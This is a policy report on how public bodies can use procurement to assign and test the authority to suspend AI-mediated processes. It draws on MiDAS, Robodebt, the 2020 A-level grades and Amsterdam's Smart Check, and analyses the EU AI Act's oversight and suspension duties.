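# Public procurement conditions on who can suspend an AI-mediated process

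## What it means to ask who can stop an AI-mediated process

Public bodies buy AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which businesses to inspect and whom to pursue for a debt. According to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026), they rely mainly on procurement to define what such systems must do and to govern how suppliers behave. A procurement condition is a requirement that the buyer writes into its tender documents or its contract. Some of these conditions cover who may halt the process before it harms people, whether the halt takes effect, and what record of it remains.

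Suppose a benefits agency has bought a system to find overpayments. The vendor's software uses another company's model to read scanned payslips, compares the wages with each person's claim, and scores the claims overnight. High-scoring claims go into a queue, a second program turns them into demand letters, and a print contractor posts the letters each morning. At half past five on a Friday, a caseworker opens a complaint and sees that the software has read one payslip as two. Eleven more files show the same mistake, and the next batch of letters goes out on Saturday morning.

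The caseworker can cancel the debt in those twelve files but has no instructions about the batch. The manager could perhaps order a halt, but nobody has ever told the manager so. The IT desk that runs the print queue answers to a different department. The vendor's support engineer can switch off the scoring in a minute, but that would not stop Saturday's letters, which are already in the agency's own queue. The engineer may also reasonably worry about shutting down a public service on a caseworker's word.

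Another party is the upstream supplier, the company that supplies the model. The vendor depends on this company, but the company may have no contract with the agency and may not know that the agency exists. Such layers are common. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes federal agencies buying models, the infrastructure that models need and the systems that use their outputs.

An upstream supplier can also stop a process at a time the agency would not choose. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on interrupting AI systems, recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned only on July 1. Any public body that had built a process on either model would have lost the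 use of that model for that period, with no say in the decision.

### The process, the system and the point of effect

The AI system in this example is the software that reads payslips and scores claims. The AI-mediated process is the whole public task in which the system's output shapes or triggers a decision or action, including the caseworkers, the queue, the letter program and the print contractor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar distinction. Its "task layer" contains the AI system, the people who work with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. The distinction matters on the Friday evening because the vendor can halt the system completely while the process goes on posting letters.

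The point of effect is the moment an output begins to affect a person or organisation. For the demand letters, this is when the contractor posts them; in other processes, it might be when a payment stops or an official orders an inspection. A halt before that moment prevents the harm, while a later one limits how many people are affected and leaves the agency to apologise and refund money. An agency can allow time for an earlier halt by setting a hold period, a deliberate delay between an output and its point of effect during which staff can still withdraw the output. Saturday's letters get a similar delay by accident because they spend hours in the print queue.

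Stop authority is the recognised power of a named role to suspend the process without first getting anyone else's consent. The stop mechanism is the technical or manual means of suspending it, such as a command that freezes the print queue or a phone call to the print contractor. The manager may have stop authority but no mechanism, while the support engineer can suspend the process without being authorised to do so.

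There is some evidence that the authority to stop an AI system is missing more often than the technology. Perez examined some 1,400 reported harms in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. Perez judged that a stop was possible in 632 of those but that something necessary was missing, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology that had not been built in the other 126.

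The exact ratio should be treated with caution. Two language models did the first coding, and they agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, before Perez resolved the differences. The database also covers private companies and individuals, not only governments. Still, among economic harms, the kind a wrong debt letter causes, the gap was one of authority in 92% of cases. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The technical means were missing in 30 of 35 of these cases, though most of those involved vehicles and robots, which are quite different from the systems a benefits office would use.

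Legislators have tended to write about the mechanism for stopping a system. Perez notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure but does not specify who may order a suspension.

### Overriding, suspending and terminating

When the caseworker cancels twelve debts, that is an override, meaning that a person replaces or rejects individual outputs while the process continues. A suspension temporarily halts all or part of the process, and termination ends the contract. People use "stopping" for all three, so a buyer who asks a vendor whether staff can "stop the AI" may get a truthful yes that refers only to overrides.

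Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool changes the report for that patient. When a pattern of errors appears, the clinical lead suspends use of the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. The suspension covers patients whose scans nobody has yet examined. In the benefits agency, the caseworker's role resembles the radiologist's, but nobody has a role like the clinical lead's.

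Contracts can also separate suspension from termination. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes procurement terms for AI in public spaces, including one on the conditions under which a city may pause or roll back a system and a separate sunset clause for decommissioning it. This separation is useful because termination is too slow and drastic for an urgent problem on a Friday evening, and ending the vendor's contract doesn't stop the letters in the print queue.

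A suspension also has to be easy enough that people will use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) contrasts the conventional emergency stop, which requires a restart procedure, with a temporary interruption that leaves the system ready to resume. It explains that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption may be costly and the restart slow. This seems likely to hold for benefits managers too. If the only way to stop the debt letters also takes down the payment system, a manager with twelve bad files and a suspicion will probably wait. Holding only the letters would be a much easier decision.

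Time limits can also make the power easier to grant. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a proposal for buildings, power and transport, would let duty engineers pause an algorithm for up to four hours when there is an immediate risk to safety or integrity. A designated municipal controller could pause a policy for up to seventy-two hours, and a civic board could impose a hold of up to thirty days. An organisation may trust a fairly junior employee with a four-hour pause but not an open-ended one.

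Someone must also have restart authority, the power to decide when the letters resume. This need not be the person who ordered the suspension.

### What a buyer can ask for

Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argued for settling these matters before deployment in an April 2026 Nextgov commentary, *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*. He argues that even if a tool passes legal review, satisfies procurement requirements and arrives with full documentation, the agency still needs someone with clear authority to act when an employee later suspects that the agency is using the tool outside the assumptions behind its approval.

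Sidney asks for override rights inside the agency, so that someone can halt or narrow a system's use without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. In this report's terms, that is stop authority, because it reaches well beyond a single output. Agencies also need auditable decision trails that show who approved the system, with what limits, what changed, and who chose to keep relying on it. Their contracts should preserve access to logs, change notices, testing information and intervention rights. Sidney writes that the government "may be buying functionality while surrendering control" if those terms are weak.

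This opinion piece offers no cases or survey of agencies to support its claim that they have failed to assign authority. Federal policy also covers more than the piece might suggest. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for US federal agencies, requires human oversight and intervention for "high-impact" AI, along with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on continued eligibility, fraud detection or penalties in benefit programmes. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices.

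Sidney seems to be right on the narrower point, though. The memorandum requires a signature from the individual who accepts the risk of a high-impact use, but its paragraph on human oversight does not require naming the individual who may halt that use.

Sidney's list also leaves something out, namely whether the halt works. Adding it gives three things for a buyer to ask for:

- **Proof of authority.** A document names the role that may suspend the process, names a deputy for evenings and weekends, and confirms that neither needs anyone's consent. The IT desk and the vendor have both seen it.
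- **Proof that the stop works.** This comes from a stop test, a timed exercise in which an authorised person suspends the process and observers check what actually halted. A test at the benefits agency would have shown that letters keep leaving after the scoring stops.
- **Proof of what happened.** A suspension record gives the account of one suspension: who ordered it, when and why, what it covered, which cases it affected and who approved the restart.

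Each of these can exist without the others. For example, an agency may have a well-drafted delegation of authority but a command that freezes the wrong queue.

### Where each proof belongs in a public purchase

Governments use different names for the stages of a purchase. The *AI Buyers Guidance* from Crown Commercial Service, the UK government's purchasing body, goes from preparation and planning, through publication, then selection, evaluation and award, to contract implementation and ongoing management. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) uses Plan, Source and Manage. The sequence below has five stages, including a separate one for acceptance, when the buyer checks the delivered system before it goes live. Acceptance is separate because it is the natural time for a full stop test.

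| Stage | What the buyer does | Proof about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Defines the use, the risks and the people involved | Authority: the public body names who may suspend and who may restart |
| Tender | Publishes requirements and questions bidders | Function, first part: bidders explain and demonstrate their stop mechanism |
| Award | Selects a vendor and signs the contract | Authority, as it binds the vendor: the contract obliges the vendor to act on the named role's order and to keep the necessary logs |
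| Acceptance | Checks the delivered system in its real setting | Function, second part: a stop test of the whole process, letters included |
| Contract management | Monitors performance, approves changes, renews or ends the contract | What happened: a record of every suspension, and repeat tests after significant changes |

Agencies can do much of this during existing procurement steps. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on buying AI, tells federal agencies to seek product demonstrations in conditions close to real operation where practicable, and to test proposed solutions as far as practicable before selecting one. An agency can ask bidders to stop the system during a demonstration. The memorandum also requires contract terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly,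 and obliges vendors to give it the access and time for independent evaluation.

None of the contract terms it lists specifies who may suspend the process. The closest is a recommendation that agencies consider requiring vendors to roll back to an earlier version when a new one fails performance standards. A rollback may well fix the payslip error, but it does not suspend the process, because the older version keeps producing letters and the queue stays full.

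The order of the stages matters most when deciding who has authority to suspend the process. Bidders cannot design a control for a role that does not exist yet, or price weekend support before the buyer has decided whether anyone may order a suspension at the weekend. An agency that leaves this decision until contract management will have to make it during its first incident.

### What the vendor can prove, and what the buyer must settle

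A vendor can provide logs and show that a stop command exists, how quickly it takes effect, what it leaves running, and which of its own staff will answer the phone outside office hours. But only the public body can ensure that a caseworker's manager has the authority to order a stop and that the agency's IT desk will carry it out. A bidder's statement that "the customer retains full control" therefore describes only what the software permits.

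*Procuring Trust* (Markham, 2026), a law firm's guide to public sector AI contracts in the UK, suggests an evidence pack that divides the work between buyer and supplier. The buyer owns a one-page brief on what the tool is for and what it will influence. The supplier provides evidence of testing, which the buyer validates in its own environment. The two sides write the monitoring and change plan together. The pack also includes a route for reviewing outputs and escalating problems, but no item that names who may suspend the service. A buyer would have to add one, and it belongs with the documents the buyer owns.

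The agency also cannot use a contract to make the vendor wholly responsible for stopping the process. A contract can allocate tasks, information rights and liability, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains, but it cannot change a role that the law assigns on the facts. Even if the vendor agrees to stop the process when needed, the agency keeps any duty that the law places on it.

The upstream supplier is harder to reach through a contract. According to a Lawfare analysis of military AI agreements, contracts bind only the parties who signed them, and enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls a vendor can maintain once its model is inside a government system or another company's platform. The same problem arises in our imaginary benefits agency, which has no agreement with the company whose model reads the payslips. The agency can, however, ask its vendor to prove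 that it can cut the model off and that it has a fallback if the model becomes unavailable.

Inside the agency, listing the power to stop the process in a delegation schedule may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for overseers to know that they may override and that doing so won't hurt their careers under a throughput metric. A manager whose appraisal depends on the number of debts recovered each month has a reason to let Saturday's batch run. Naming more people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. If the benefits agency gives the power to both the caseworker's manager and the head of IT, it should also say which of them the caseworker calls first.

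## How automated public decisions were stopped in past cases, and how late

Michigan and Australia have both run something like the imaginary benefits agency with the misread payslips. Each government compared wage records with benefit claims, raised debts automatically, and continued long after someone had pointed out a serious fault. Three other cases are useful comparisons: Australia's penalty system for jobseekers, the algorithm that graded English A-levels in 2020, and a welfare model that Amsterdam dropped after a pilot.

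Of the five cases, only the Amsterdam model used machine learning. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automation in government, separates systems that follow rules written by people from systems that infer their rules from past data, and the other four are much closer to the first kind. They are still relevant because whether anyone may halt a batch of notices, and whether that person hears about the errors, doesn't depend on how the software reached its result. If anything, systems with fixed rules should be easier to stop, because a lawyer can read the rule and object before it runs, whereas with a learned model staff may have to wait for a pattern of bad outputs before they can object.

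### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent that person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within ten days online, or fourteen on paper, the system made a finding of intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal before the system demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could garnish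 their wages.

A software company, FAST Enterprises, configured the system, while the agency controlled the decision rules. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, helped write the tender and managed the project. The tender required software able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the same court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. But CSG had also advised that an examiner should review the system's recommended decisions. The process the agency bought left out this examiner, the only person in the ordinary flow of work who could have held back a bad finding.

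Warnings came within months. On 29 April 2014, an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The worker had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud. In July, another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read the relevant information. The *Detroit Free Press* found these decisions through a records request, and its account appears in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. CSG's reports to the agency in May and September 2014 mostly praised MiDAS, but they also described problems with records converted from the old computer system.

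The agency stopped making fraud findings without human intervention on 7 August 2015, a little over fifteen months after the "glitch" decision.

The agency's director could have shut MiDAS off sooner. She took the post in April 2014, received updates on the system every week or two, and had the authority to approve changes to it. She ordered the shut-off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She testified that she had been unaware of "issues" with it. An agency lawyer testified that his advice against the fraud decision trees "went unheeded", but the District Court could not tell whether he had given it to her, her predecessor or both. No trial tested this testimony. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), an appeals court later gave both officials immunity from the remaining claims, without deciding whether the agency's notices had violated the constitution.

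The director did not concede that MiDAS was unlawful. When the US Department of Labor objected in September 2015, a month after the shut-off, she replied that her agency had found no rule restricting automated decisions. The case is a useful precedent for drafting stop authority because it shows that an official can halt a process when its results look wrong and leave the legal argument until later. A rule requiring proof of illegality first would have kept MiDAS running until at least November, when the Department of Labor issued its formal finding.

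The stop ended automatic findings, but debts from earlier findings were already in collection, where MiDAS sent monthly notices and started tax intercepts by itself. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collection. One claimant, Kristen Mendyk, lost tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, nearly a year after the shut-off. She later admitted the alleged fraud in a consent judgment, so her case shows how long collection lasted, not that the finding against her was false. In a settlement announced in February 2017, the state agreed to suspend all collection activity under the automated system.

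Michigan's unemployment agency completed a full review of 62,784 fraud cases in which people had not appealed, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or roughly 44,000 in total. The agency said that in most of these reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The often-cited 93% error rate overstates the damage because it comes from a review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

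Staff could also make fraud findings, but they applied the same decision trees as the software. This kind of human check lowered the error rate only to 44%, which suggests that putting a person back into each case is a poor substitute for letting someone suspend all of them.

The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. The parties to a separate class action announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022. The court gave its final approval only in January 2024, more than eight years after the shut-off, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were expected to receive a share.

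### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain, and it demanded money from people who could not disprove the discrepancy.

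Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January. Averaging would show that person earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing. Michigan had made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency attributed 72% of the reversals it had made so far that year to averaging.

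Department officers developed Robodebt, so no software vendor can be blamed for the delay in stopping it. The Department of Social Services had been warned in November 2014, before the scheme existed, when it received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* recounts. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved the following March did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

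By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. Karen Harfield, the official then responsible for rolling it out, could see a reason to stop it but had no authority to do so. Around 4 January 2017 she suggested to her superior that the department consider declaring a major incident and check whether its original assumptions still held. By Harfield's account, the superior angrily dismissed the idea and said that she, not Harfield, decided what counted as a major incident.

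The department paused the scheme that month, which shows that it could, but it did so to improve people's experience of the letters, the online portal and entering fortnightly income. That same week, another official had asked what legal authority the department had for averaging, and a colleague replied that finding the answer would be "a very complex job". In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was consistent with legislation and policy, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior Social Services official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

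The 2017 pause is probably the most instructive event in these cases. Someone had the authority to stop the scheme and the mechanism worked, but the scheme resumed with its central fault intact and ran that way for more than two years. The failure was in how it restarted, because nobody had to show that averaging was lawful before the letters resumed, and the outside assurance relied on evidence from a department with an interest in the answer.

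In July 2017 a director at the tax office, which supplied the income data, asked Human Services to give an assurance about how it was using the data or else "cease and desist", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. That month a barrister told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and the department's general counsel passed a summary to its secretary. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave Social Services advice that bore directly on Robodebt, but it did not urgently share the advice with Human Services. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme concluded that disclosure should have led Human Services to approach the Solicitor-General sooner, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

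In March 2019 a government solicitor advised that Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman contesting a A$40,000 debt, had a "very good" chance of winning. The department recalculated and dropped her debt, so the test case never reached judgment. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that another eight months passed before the government wound the scheme back. Correcting her debt was an override in the sense used earlier. It shows how overrides can delay a suspension, because it removed the one case that threatened to expose the rule and left the rule in force for everyone else.

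Australia's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of robodebt's income averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). It later refunded the debts or reduced them to zero. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that about A$112 million in compensation was distributed in 2022 and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, with some payments not due to start until mid-2028.

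The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern how warnings are handled. It recommended, for instance, that managers have a process for responding to feedback from frontline staff, and that Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. The commission also asked the government to consider having a body monitor and audit automated decisions. None of the 57 recommendations specifies a role with the authority to suspend a scheme while it is in dispute.

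### Jobseekers, exam grades and a welfare pilot

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, suspends, reduces or cancels payments when jobseekers miss appointments or other obligations. It runs on government software that applies fixed rules to reports from employment service providers, many of them private companies. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over certain cancellations, but the software kept cancelling payments. The employment department paused cancellations of that type in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost payments unlawfully between those dates.

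In this case, the first credible warning was arguably the amendment to the statute. The department administering the statute could have found the problem without a whistleblower by checking whether its software reflected the change. The head of the department evidently had the power to order a pause, because that is how the cancellations ended, about 27 months after the amendment took effect.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, acted much faster, but still too late to prevent harm. After the government cancelled exams in 2020, teachers estimated students' grades and Ofqual adjusted the estimates with a statistical formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. On 11 July, the House of Commons Education Committee warned that this approach might disadvantage some groups and pressed Ofqual to publish its model. Students received their grades on 13 August, and about 39% of A-level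 grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Four days later, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula and gave students their teachers' estimates where these were higher.

Universities had already used the lower grades to turn applicants away, so after the reversal it was much easier to restore applicants' grades than their places. There had been a hold period, because the grades existed for days before anyone outside the system saw them, and Scotland had reversed a similar exercise on 11 August. Ofqual and ministers had the means and the power to use that period, but chose to proceed.

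Amsterdam ended its Smart Check project in November 2023, after a pilot on real welfare applications that year. The city had developed a machine-learning model to select applications for investigation, tested it for bias and adjusted it before the pilot. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on. In the pilot, the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and it showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025.

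Amsterdam's decision to end its pilot does not prove that it had a good stop mechanism. A pilot is easier to end than a programme because no budget yet depends on the savings and staff still know how to do the work without the model. This is also a reason to run pilots. Amsterdam had arranged to compare the model with its caseworkers before relying on it, so the disappointing result went to people who were expecting to make a decision.

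### From warning to stop

| Case | Who built it | First credible warning | Stop | Interval | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | FAST Enterprises, to the agency's rules | Appeal decision, April 2014 | August 2015 | 15 months | Information reaching the director; power to stop collections |
| Robodebt | The department | Legal advice, November 2014 | November 2019, after a pause in 2017 | 5 years | Willingness to act |
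| Targeted Compliance Framework | Government | Change in the law, April 2022 | July 2024 | 27 months | Information about the mismatch between law and software |
| A-level grades | Ofqual | Committee report, July 2020 | August 2020 | 5 weeks | Willingness to act before results day |
| Smart Check | The city | Pilot results, 2023 | November 2023 | Months | Nothing essential |

These intervals depend on what counts as a credible warning. Stopping Robodebt took five years from the first legal advice, about three from the public outcry, and eight months from the government solicitor's view of the Masterton case. In April 2014, a single judge's remark about a glitch in MiDAS might reasonably have been taken to describe an isolated error. By the end of that summer, there were more appeal decisions, and two consultants' reports were due or delivered, so it is harder to see why nobody had counted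 the decisions.

The diagnoses in the last column are also judgements, and Robodebt's is the least clear-cut. The two departments certainly failed to share information. But both of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings of corrupt conduct concern officials who misled others, so the lack of information looks more like a result of unwillingness than a separate cause.

All five processes had a mechanism for halting new decisions and somebody senior enough to use it. This seems to conflict with Perez's finding that legal or institutional authority was the usual gap in AI incidents. Part of the explanation is that only people at the top had that authority. Harfield and the head of Michigan's collections unit were both close to the problem but could not stop it without first persuading a manager further up. Perez was also counting incidents in which nothing stopped the system, whereas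 all five of these processes eventually stopped.

These cases are not a representative sample. Most are famous because a court, ombudsman or commission investigated a long delay, whereas a manager who quickly halted a faulty batch of letters probably left no public record. The cases can therefore show which elements were absent when a stop came late, but not how often a stop clause would have worked.

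### What a procurement condition could have supplied

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, offers the strongest case for setting suspension conditions through procurement, because the harmful feature was in the tender. Michigan could have required a hold period between a fraud finding and its notice. It could also have required a stop command that halted collections, and tested it on a debt already queued for collection. Neither requirement would have needed unusual technology.

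A contract can also require information. FAST moved into support and maintenance after the launch, and CSG was already sending the agency performance reports. A clause could have required a monthly count of fraud findings overturned on appeal, delivered to the person with authority to stop the system. According to the Michigan agency, judges reversed or modified its decision in 41% of appealed cases even in the year to September 2016, after the shut-off, so a high reversal rate alone would not have singled out MiDAS. A rising rate, or several judges naming the same fault, would have been a better trigger for action.

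For the Targeted Compliance Framework, the useful condition is that whenever the governing law changes, the affected function stays off until a named official confirms that the software matches the new text. A buyer can put this condition into a vendor's change-control terms. Where the government runs its own software, it has to issue the rule as an internal instruction.

Procurement could have done little about the decision to publish the A-level grades, since Ofqual had designed the formula and using it was national policy. A buyer in a similar position can at least require a usable fallback to be ready before the results take effect, because officials are more likely to hold back bad results if they have something else to issue.

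The case for procurement conditions is weakest in Robodebt. No clause can make a department act on unwelcome legal advice, and there was no main supplier to bind. But the tax office supplied the data, and its July 2017 request would have had some force if an agreement had let it withhold income records until it received a written assurance about their use. Letting an outside party suspend a process brings its own problems, but this suspension would not have depended on the department's willingness to stop itself. A restart condition might also have helped by requiring officials to sign an answer on whether averaging was legal before the 2017 pause could end, although they could still have signed a false one.

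The Smart Check case suggests that buying in stages is the least burdensome condition. A contract can limit the first stage to a pilot, state in advance what the system must do better than existing staff, and require a new decision before wider use. The default is then to stop, and anyone who wants to continue has to make the case for it.

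## What a certificate or conformity assessment shows about stopping

A bidder may answer a public buyer's questions about stopping an AI system by sending compliance documents. In the European Union, these could include a declaration that the system conforms to the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Both are useful evidence about the vendor, but neither covers the staff, queues and contractors on the buyer's side, where most of the delays in Michigan and Australia arose.

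In a conformity assessment, a provider, or in some cases an outside body, establishes that a system meets legal requirements. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or management system meets a specified standard. Under the Act, the provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. The benefits agency with the misread payslips would be a deployer, and its vendor would be a provider.

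### How EU conformity assessment works

The Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the sensitive uses that count, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the agency's overpayment software would almost certainly be high-risk. Plenty of other public software is not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and one of its recitals appears to place tools that score permit and licence applications outside the high-risk class. Software that only follows rules written by people is probably not AI under the Act, so MiDAS and Robodebt would probably have needed no assessment.

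The use also determines who assesses the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. For benefits, education, employment and most other Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale, acts as the notified body.

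AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which may involve a notified body. VDE, a German engineering association, points out that the Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses.

The provider of the overpayment software would make three checks under the Act's internal control procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It would verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, and examine its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It would also verify that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body makes similar checks and then keeps the quality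 system under surveillance.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking that signals compliance, and registers the system in an EU database. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the full list of the provider's duties from Article 16. Only a notified body issues a certificate. This procedure does not produce one, so an agency that asks a benefits vendor for its "AI Act certificate" receives the declaration instead, which is the vendor's own statement about its product.

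The technical documentation would tell the agency more, because it should explain how the stop function works. But Article 16 requires the provider to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and gives customers no such right. An agency that wants to see test results for the stop function has to ask for them in the tender or the contract. Registration is easier to check, and a public authority has to check it anyway, because Article 26 forbids the authority to use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the database.

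A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider predetermined and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and must take on the assessment.

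Most changes inside the agency don't affect the validity of the vendor's declaration. It would still be valid if the agency hired a new print contractor, closed its weekend desk or moved the manager who knows how to stop the letters.

### What the Act requires about stopping

Article 14 governs the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. It could therefore comply partly by writing in its instructions that the deployer should appoint a duty supervisor. The provider's assessment does not cover whether the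 deployer appoints one.

The stop in Article 14 applies to the AI system, so a button that halts the scoring but leaves Saturday's letters in the agency's queue would probably satisfy it. A "safe state" is easy to picture for a robot arm but harder to define for a benefits system, where freezing the system might also freeze people's payments. The buyer has to decide which functions should halt and which should carry on.

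EU legislators required at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for stopping a system, a gap that Perez noted.

Article 26 comes closer, because it applies to the deployer. Its main duties, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are these:

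- The deployer assigns oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and gives them support.
- It monitors the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- It keeps the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.

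Article 26 therefore requires authority and, in some circumstances, suspension. But it places the duty to suspend on the agency as a whole, without specifying which official carries it out, and "authority" could mean no more than the power to cancel a single debt. The provider could not settle the matter, because the deployer remains free to organise its own staff. The Commission must issue guidelines on the article, and these might define "authority" more precisely.

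The trigger for suspension is also hard to apply under time pressure. A manager on a Friday evening can't be expected to decide before the print run whether twelve misread payslips amount to a risk to fundamental rights or are an ordinary error that caseworkers can correct. An agency can set itself a lower threshold, as Michigan's director in effect did with MiDAS. The trigger also covers only use that follows the instructions. If staff have departed from the instructions, the agency is already in breach of another paragraph, but that paragraph does not mention suspension.

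Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight and what they will do if the risks materialise, including their internal governance and complaint arrangements. Of the documents the Act requires, this is probably the best place to name the role with authority to order a stop. Article 27 does not require a name, a deputy or a test, but an agency can add them.

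Article 20 covers the opposite problem, a stop ordered by the vendor. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. The article gives customers no notice period, so a provider could lawfully disable the agency's scoring without advance warning, and the agency would need a way to do the work without it. Article 20 does not help when the product conforms and the fault lies in how the agency has connected it to the letter program.

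The Act gives the vendor some leverage over the upstream supplier that the agency lacks. Under Article 25, a provider and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. The exception for some free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

### When these duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late.

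| Type of system | Date from which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as benefits, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
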